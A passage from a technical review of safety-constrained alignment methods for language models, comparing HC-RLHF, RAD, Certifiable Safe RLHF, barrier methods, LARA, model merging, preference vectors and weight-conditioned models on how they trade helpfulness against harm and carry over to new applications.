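In 30 runs of the whole HC-RLHF procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 30 policies broke the limit, though the procedure allowed a 10% chance of returning one that did. If the true failure rate were 10%, a result that good would happen about 4% of the time, so the guarantee seems to hold. Safe RLHF was not run 30 times for comparison. A separate test on Llama-3.2-3B used five thresholds from 0 to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

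In the earlier experiment with the same base model, even −5 was unachievable. Training can move a policy further than picking from 20 answers can, but the two cost models probably also had different scales.

The guarantee covers only average cost, so in the three-response example, a policy could pass the test on 4,000 answers while giving the harmful one about 35% of the time. HC-RLHF can give high confidence that average cost is below zero, but the cost model was trained only on comparisons, so no safety label defines what zero means. The proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

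GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts, with 15 ties, and more harmless on 46, with 25 ties. A more cautious limit wouldn't normally make a model more helpful, so something else about the training may have contributed.

### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all of a policy's costs with those of the reference model. It starts from a statistical concept called first-order stochastic dominance. If each model's responses are sorted from lowest cost to highest, the policy is safer in this strict sense when its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any percentile.

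That can be too strict. In the three-response example, the policy with an average cost of zero gives the harmful answer less often than the reference model (36% against 50%), but it also refuses less often (7% against 20%). Between the 7th and 20th percentiles, its cost is −1 where the reference model's is −2, so it fails the requirement, even though few people would object to a model that replaces some refusals with safe partial answers.

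Their method, RAD, uses a looser requirement:

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ.

Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) are the costs of the reference model and the policy at percentile q (written as a fraction), and w(q) is the weight given to that percentile. The formula requires the weighted improvements to total at least κ, which the researchers set to 10.

The formula leaves out any percentile where the policy got worse. Suppose training lowers the cost of the safest 90% of responses by 20 points and raises the cost of the least safe 10% by 50. With equal weights, the improvements total 18, which satisfies the requirement despite the 50-point rise. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method guarantees an improvement of κ only if costs don't rise at any percentile. They report that such increases typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

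A developer can choose w to concentrate on the worst responses, for example by counting only the 10% with the highest costs. Suppose that 10% had to have an average cost of at most zero in the running example. At most a third of them could then be harmful, or 3.3% of all responses, compared with 36% under a limit on the overall average.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting. For a fair comparison, they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, because the reference model's average cost was about zero. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model rated safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's responses less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

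| Weighting | Rated safe | RAD less harmful | Tie | RAD more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All percentiles equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Costliest 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Exponential (rises towards the worst) | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power (rises towards the worst) | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time. With equal weights, RAD did no better, which makes sense because it then mostly controls the average. The exponential and power weightings did better on HarmBench and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model. Counting only the highest 10% of costs made the policy less helpful, and its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between runs. RAD also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

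Chittepu and colleagues suggest that developers could choose different weightings for a medical service and a general assistant. This gives developers useful control over rare, severe harms, but they have to choose a whole curve of weights as well as κ.

### A fixed penalty, if it is large enough

The penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies only while average cost exceeds the threshold, so a fixed ν doesn't have to balance reward against cost. The paper proves that if ν is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the threshold by at most ε. Its average reward is at least as high as that of any policy that stays within the threshold.

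In the proof, a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than ε loses more than R_max to the penalty, so its total is below zero. A policy within the limit loses nothing, so its total is below zero only if its average reward is negative. The paper allows negative rewards, so the weight ν must be twice as large. With rewards between −10 and 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee needs a weight of 200.

The developers used a more moderate weight in practice. When they let ν vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe. With ν fixed at 30, all responses were safe, but many became much less helpful. One likely reason is that the penalty sometimes switches on by chance when the policy is close to the limit, and a weight of 30 then pushes the policy well away from it. According to the paper, the right ν depends on the task.

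The training limit still applies to the average, but the paper also describes a limit on single responses. The model drafts several answers, and the system subtracts ν × max(0, C − threshold) from each one's reward. The user sees the highest-scoring answer. If at least one draft is within the threshold and ν is large enough, the chosen answer's cost can exceed the threshold by at most ε. With ten drafts, over 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. This method requires ten times as much generation per answer, and it relies on the cost model to detect harm.

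### When the multiplier and the policy chase each other

A changing λ can keep the policy from settling. If the policy is too harmful, λ rises until average cost is back at the limit. By then λ may be higher than necessary, so the policy keeps getting safer and less helpful until λ starts to fall, again too late.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, made this worse by keeping weights high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. The team used little momentum and kept the weights within fixed bounds.

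Over a whole cycle, the periods of too much and too little caution roughly cancel, so many guarantees cover only the average over all training steps. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each request.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proposes optimistic updates. At each step, the algorithm predicts the next policy and the next λ from the most recent values, then updates each using the prediction for the other, so that λ responds to where the policy is heading.

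In the earlier two-number example, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.1 left the pair about 145 times as far from the solution after 1,000 steps as it started. Optimistic updates shrink the distance by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps the pair is at less than 1% of its original distance.

The paper proves that the final policy converges to the best one if the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses. For a real network, it proves only that the final policy gets close, within a distance that depends on the errors in estimating rewards and costs and on how well the network can represent the ideal policy. Those errors are hard to measure for a large model, so a developer can't use the proof to work out how far the last version might be from the limit.

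Dhillon and colleagues avoid the chase by calculating the multiplier from the current slack, which is how far inside its limit the policy is. They add a logarithmic barrier to the training objective, a penalty that grows steeply as the slack runs out. With one constraint, the barrier has the same effect as a multiplier of

μ / max(slack, μ²),

where μ sets how sharp the barrier is and shrinks during training.

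| Slack | Multiplier at μ = 0.1 | Multiplier at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| None, or limit broken | 10 | 100 |

The multiplier drops as soon as the policy moves away from the limit. Unlike λ, it doesn't build up over many steps, although the method smooths its estimate of the slack over recent batches. Late in training, a constraint has almost no effect unless the policy is very close to breaking it.

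Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions while keeping average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness above set minimums. They compared the barrier with learned multipliers like those in Safe RLHF, and found the multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Both methods met the minimums, but the learned multipliers overshot them and did worse on the main task, predicting good responses. With both minimums set to 3, the prediction error was 0.822 with learned multipliers and 0.814 with the barrier, compared with 0.805 for fine-tuning without minimums. These differences are small, and the barrier method has no guarantee of convergence for a language model. The developer also has to choose the starting value of μ and how fast it shrinks.

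### How much tuning remains

Most of the remaining settings, such as the step size for λ or the schedule for μ, affect whether training reaches the limit. Developers can check whether it did by measuring the final policy, and can reuse settings that worked before. To set the limit, they have to decide how much harm is acceptable, which they can't determine by measuring the policy.

A limit is easier to choose when it has familiar units. Dhillon and colleagues also trained models to keep their average response length within a range. A model given a range of 75 to 100 tokens averaged 88, and anyone can judge whether that is the length they wanted. An average cost of −3 is about as hard to judge as a weight of 2. The share of responses that people would call unsafe is much easier to discuss, which is another reason to prefer a chance constraint.

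Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of responses to be unsafe, as judged by human reviewers. If the algorithm only accepts a limit on average cost, the developer has to try a limit, train, count the unsafe responses and try again. Tuning ν by hand requires the same trial and error, but the limit is still the better number to adjust because equal steps in ν can have very unequal effects, as they did in the best-of-20 experiment.

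Finding the weight λ for a given limit is the easy part. In the ideal problem, average cost never rises as λ increases, so Chittepu and colleagues can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range. Ten halvings narrow a range of 0 to 20 to a width of 0.02. The search uses scores from a fixed sample of responses and requires no training.

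## Moving to a new application

Dai and colleagues object to hand-set weights partly because they make a model hard to deploy quickly in different applications. Their argument needs four premises:

- Different applications need different balances between helpfulness and harm.
- A weight that suits one application doesn't suit another.
- Finding a new weight takes several training runs.
- A threshold carries over to a new application better than a weight does.

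"Safe RLHF" says its process "can be extended to scenarios beyond Helpful and Harmless" but doesn't test a second application, and it leaves other kinds of preference and longer conversations to future work. Evidence that each of the method's premises holds in a new application therefore has to come from elsewhere.

### What differs between applications

Developers of different applications can disagree about which answers are harmful, and changing the weight on cost can't settle that. The staff of a poison-control service have to discuss lethal doses, while a homework helper for children rarely should. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 4 to both a clear statement of a lethal dose and a piece of hate speech. A weight low enough to allow the dose would also allow the hate speech.

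The poison-control developer needs a different cost model, and probably new labels, whether they set a weight or a limit. Collecting labels is slow and expensive. For Safe RLHF, a data company screened about 200 candidates to find 70 suitable annotators, and Dai and colleagues describe the costs as substantial. In a case like this, labelling would probably delay deployment more than finding ν would.

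Changing the weight or the limit makes sense when the developers agree on what is harmful but differ in how much harm they will accept.

### What carries over

In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the reference model gave the full harmful answer 50% of the time, the partial answer 30% and the refusal 20%. A weight of about 0.83 brought the average cost to zero. Suppose the developer now moves to an application where users word their requests differently, and the reference model gives the three responses 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. The scores and β stay the same. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps one number from the original application.

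| What the developer keeps | Weight | Harmful answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of zero | 0.15 | 35% | 61% | 5% | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Weight of 0.83 | 0.83 | 6% | 82% | 12% | −0.94 | 1.29 |
| Improvement of 0.3 on the reference model's average cost | 2.3 | Under 1% | 60% | 40% | −1.40 | 0.50 |

A developer who wants the same average cost in every application can't reuse the same weight. In the new application, a weight of only about 0.15 meets the old limit, and keeping 0.83 lowers the average reward from 1.91 to 1.29. Using 0.15 in the original application would be more dangerous, because the policy would give the harmful answer 82% of the time, at an average cost of 1.44.

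But the old limit may be wrong for the new application. The reference model's average cost there is already −1.1, so training to a limit of zero would raise the share of harmful answers from 10% to 35%. Many developers would prefer the policy trained with the old weight, even though its average reward is lower.

The last row requires a minimum improvement over the reference model, the kind of limit Huang and colleagues prefer. They point out that this limit makes the safety gain explicit and is unaffected if the safety model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt. Within one application, a developer can convert either kind of limit into the other by adding or subtracting the reference model's average score. When carried over to a new application, however, the two can lead to very different policies. In the original application, the limit of zero required an improvement of 0.3. Requiring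 the same improvement in the new application makes the policy refuse 40% of the time.

Real thresholds have needed changing too. Chittepu and colleagues used one dataset with two small base models. They limited average cost to −4 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because the Llama model was already much safer by their cost scores before they applied any limit. The weights that met these limits were 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Dai and colleagues moved their limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, although the application had not changed. They also retuned the hand-set coefficient on a training term that makes the policy keep imitating ordinary instruction data, using 8, 2 and 1 in successive rounds.

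A limit on the share of unsafe responses is more likely to carry over to a new application, but the developer still has to decide whether, say, 1% is acceptable for the new users.

### How many training runs

Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights, and Moskovitz and colleagues used ten trial runs to choose theirs. A developer could usually manage with fewer runs. In the ideal problem, average cost never rises as the weight rises, so each run shows whether the next weight should be higher or lower. If the search starts with the range Dai and colleagues covered, 0.01 to 100, five runs would find the right weight to within a factor of about 1.3.

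A constrained method should need only one training run if its step sizes work the first time, but it has to be run again for every new limit and usually for every new application. λ stops changing when training ends, so a Safe RLHF model doesn't become more careful when a new group of users sends riskier prompts. Its average cost met the limit on the training prompts, and a developer who wants the same assurance for other prompts has to train on those.

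Adjusting λ automatically probably cuts the work from several runs to one. That is useful, but most people might not call it rapid deployment.

### Calculating the weight before training

A developer can also choose a fixed weight with only one training run. Huang and colleagues calculate the weight, λ, from a sample of the reference model's responses, using the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. For a candidate λ, they average the costs of the sampled responses, weighting each response by e^((R − λC)/β), to estimate the average cost of a policy trained at that λ.

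In the example, ten responses from the new application consist of one harmful answer, five partial answers and four refusals. At λ = 0.15 and β = 1, each harmful answer counts 14.9 times, each partial answer 5.2 times and each refusal 0.5 times. The total cost is about (1 × 14.9 × 2) − (5 × 5.2 × 1) − (4 × 0.5 × 2), or roughly zero, which shows without any training that 0.15 is the right weight for a limit of zero.

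Huang and colleagues tested the calculation on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They picked eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, calculated the weight for each, and trained a model with it. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones and nearly met the requirements. They used the same safety model to predict and measure the improvements, so the experiment shows that the calculation predicts how training changes the scores, but it can't show that the scores are right.

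The calculation needs many responses to each prompt. The weights stabilized with about 600 prompts, but they were too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a small sample contains few unusually safe responses, which makes a strict limit look harder to meet than it is.

If only the limit or β changes, the developer can reuse the scored sample and repeat a quick calculation. If the users change, the developer needs a new sample of prompts and responses. In both cases the developer then trains the model once. Huang and colleagues also describe a version for developers who have preference data but no reward or safety model. The developer first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety, and uses their probabilities as scores. This version did slightly worse, mainly because those probabilities were inaccurate measures of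 helpfulness and safety.

### LARA: choosing among drafts

In July 2026 Chittepu and colleagues published LARA (Lagrangian reward augmentation), which leaves the language model's parameters alone. The developer calculates λ much as Huang and colleagues do, then uses it to pick the best of several drafts:

1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts.
2. A reward model and a cost model score all 40,000 responses.
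3. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible weights, finds the λ that meets the limit.
4. For each user's prompt, the language model writes 20 drafts, and the user sees the one with the highest R − λC.

To allow for error, Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which takes about two minutes, and use a λ higher than 97.5% of the resulting values. They advise generating at least as many drafts for each user as there were responses per prompt in the search, because with fewer drafts λ would be too aggressive. Huang and colleagues' weights came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. LARA uses only 20, so a developer probably shouldn't reuse its λ to train a model.

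For Llama-3.2-3B and a limit of −4, λ came to 0.6. On test prompts from the same dataset, lower values of λ broke the limit, while higher values met it but reduced helpfulness, as the theory predicts. Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen-2.5-3B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

They then compared λ = 0.6 with λ = 0 and λ = 2 on 1,024 test prompts, using published reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges. With λ = 0, the chosen responses were very harmful. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2 made them only slightly safer and noticeably less helpful. At 0.6, LARA gave more helpful responses than SafeDPO and was competitive on harmlessness. Safe RLHF still balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best of all the methods, so LARA loses some performance by skipping training.

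Safe RLHF also ranked first when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 10, but LARA's ratings hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o-mini partly merges helpfulness and harmlessness. Across all methods and values of λ, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The researchers therefore recommend using the reward and cost models to judge the trade-off.

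Chittepu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but λ may also affect these particular cost models' scores more than it affects people's judgments. If an independent judge hardly distinguishes λ = 0 from λ = 2, a developer shouldn't be too confident that 0.6 is a real improvement on either. Human ratings could settle this, but the study included none.

The main risk in a new application is that real prompts will differ from those used to find λ. In the three-response example, a developer who calibrated on the second application and deployed in the first would use 0.15 where 0.83 was needed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and offer the cautious choice of λ as a rule of thumb. Resampling helps if the 2,000 prompts are an unlucky draw from the right population, but not much if they come from the wrong one, because no resample can contain a kind of prompt that the original set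 lacks. All their calibration and test prompts came from *BeaverTails*, so they didn't test a second application.

A developer with prompts from the new application can recalibrate by generating and scoring one batch of responses. But each answer then requires generating 20 drafts instead of one, and scoring all 20. This may cost less than another training run for a service with few users, but almost certainly won't for a popular one.

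### Steering each token

Other methods apply the balance while the model generates text, so they don't need 20 complete drafts. At each step, they take the reference model's log probability for each candidate token and add a multiple of a score for the text so far, including that token. Chittepu and colleagues also tried λ = 0.6 with these methods.

Unfinished text is hard to score. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete responses, which isn't designed to judge partial ones. PARGS trains on unfinished responses but assumes that each is as good or bad as the full response it came from. CD-Q predicts what the finished response will score and worked best of the three. By the reward model's scores, though, all three made the model less helpful than it was without steering. The λ is also only approximate here, because calculating it exactly would require considering every possible completion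 at each token.

A developer who has already trained one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can combine their predictions instead. *Decoding-time language model alignment with multiple objectives*, a 2024 paper that *One Model for All* (2026) cites, takes this approach. The formula for the best policy shows why it can work. If the helpfulness model is proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β) and the harmlessness model to π_ref · e^(−C/β), then

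π_help^w · π_harmless^(1−w) ∝ π_ref · e^((wR − (1−w)C)/β).

Mixing the two models with weight w gives the same policy as training on R − νC with ν = (1 − w)/w and a KL coefficient of β/w. An equal mix (w = 1/2) corresponds to ν = 1 with β doubled. This equivalence holds for complete responses, so mixing one token at a time only approximates it. Changing w requires no training, but both models have to run for every token.

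### Averaging and adding parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes combining the two models once, before anybody uses them. The developer trains one model on each reward from the same starting point, then averages their parameters:

θ = w · θ_help + (1 − w) · θ_harmless.

Averaging two networks produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. The average is not generally guaranteed to behave like a compromise between the two, but it often did in the experiments in *Rewarded soups*, and the method gave a good range of trade-offs.

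Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use subtraction as well. They start from one fine-tuned model and train four versions of it with DPO. One learns from the helpfulness comparisons and one from the harmlessness comparisons. The other two learn from the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so they become unhelpful and harmful. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector φ_help, and the harmlessness vector φ_harmless comes from the other two models in the same way. The developer adds both to the starting model:

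θ = θ_base + η_help · φ_help + η_harmless · φ_harmless.

Changing the coefficients η takes seconds and needs no GPU. To add a third quality, the developer trains two more models and keeps the existing vectors unchanged.

Liang and colleagues set both of this method's coefficients to 1 and compared it with parameter averaging and their own Safe RLHF runs. Higher is better in every column. The first two score columns show the output of the Safe RLHF project's reward model and the negated output of its cost model.

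| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness (GPT-4o) | Harmlessness (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Averaging | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Averaging | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
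| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Averaging | −1.81 | 2.90 | 4.90 | 8.70 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Preference vectors | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 |

The reward and cost models scored averaging above Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness for two of the three base models. Safe RLHF's very low helpfulness on Mistral suggests that its settings didn't suit that model, so a better-tuned run might well have won. But a developer who wants to redeploy quickly has to worry that settings that worked on one model will do poorly on another. Preference vectors always gave more helpful but less harmless responses than averaging, so neither method is clearly better.

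The coefficients η are still hand-set weights, and they have no natural units. Doubling η_harmless doubles a change in the parameters but doesn't necessarily double the change in harmlessness. A developer with a limit to meet still has to try a value, generate responses and score them, but doesn't need a new training run for each attempt.

### Models that take the weights as input

Another approach is to train one model on many different balances and tell it which one to use. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put the desired reward scores in the prompt and train the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer can then change the balance by asking for different scores. They report needing about 10% of the computing time of a multi-objective reinforcement-learning baseline.

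Other methods feed the weights into the network's parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. Conditional Language Policy (CLP) feeds the weights into the attention layers, which control how the model uses earlier tokens. Panacea puts the weights into an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. The weights control how strongly the adapter acts in particular directions.

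However, a model may learn to ignore the weights. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* compares several such methods with its own, LambdaMix, which trains one adapter for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness adds 70% of the first adapter and 30% of the second, and training combines the two rewards in the same shares. With LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight from one extreme to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points and average harmlessness by 1.98. With the weights in the prompt, these changes were only 0.30 and 0.38 points. When training varied the reward weights but always mixed the adapters equally, they fell to 0.14 and 0.17.

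The paper also counts what each approach needs on that model. A completion is one response generated during training.

| Approach | Training runs | Completions | Extra parameters stored | Balances available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Merging two models | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Choosing among adapters with a trained router | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
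| One model per fixed weight | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

LambdaMix at equal weights beat all ten fixed-weight models, five trained with GRPO and five with GDPO, on both scores. In the ideal problem, a model trained for one balance should do at least as well at that balance as a model trained for all of them. LambdaMix may have done better because it had twice as many trainable parameters as each fixed-weight model and because its training started at equal weights before moving to more extreme ones.

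Changing the weight doesn't always move an individual response's scores in the expected direction. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B about manipulation techniques in marketing, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.5 lowered the response's harmlessness score from 10.6 to 5.8, but raising the weight to 1 increased the score to 7.8. Averages were more predictable. Average helpfulness moved in the wrong direction at only one step, and average harmlessness never did.

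A model that accepts any weights can also be given a weight of zero on harmlessness. The paper recommends testing the available settings for harmful output and restricting them where necessary. This testing takes much longer than choosing a setting for a new application, which may take seconds.

### Rules given as text

All of these methods keep one definition of harm and change how much weight harm gets. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) lets the definition change with the application by giving the model a written description of what that application allows.

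Its researchers first tried putting the rules in the prompt with a few examples. They suspected that a model's built-in safety training might stop it from following more permissive rules, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove that training. The resulting model still followed the safety rules poorly, though its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and instruction-following, barely changed (from 9.03 to 8.98). Training a model specifically to follow such rules worked better, and also worked for rule sets that hadn't appeared in training. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may need less of this training.

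Written rules don't guarantee any particular rate of harmful responses, so a developer still has to measure how often the model breaks them. But the developer can move to a new application just by editing the text and testing the result. The poison-control service could allow answers about lethal doses and still forbid hate speech, which no value of ν could do with the cost model in that example.
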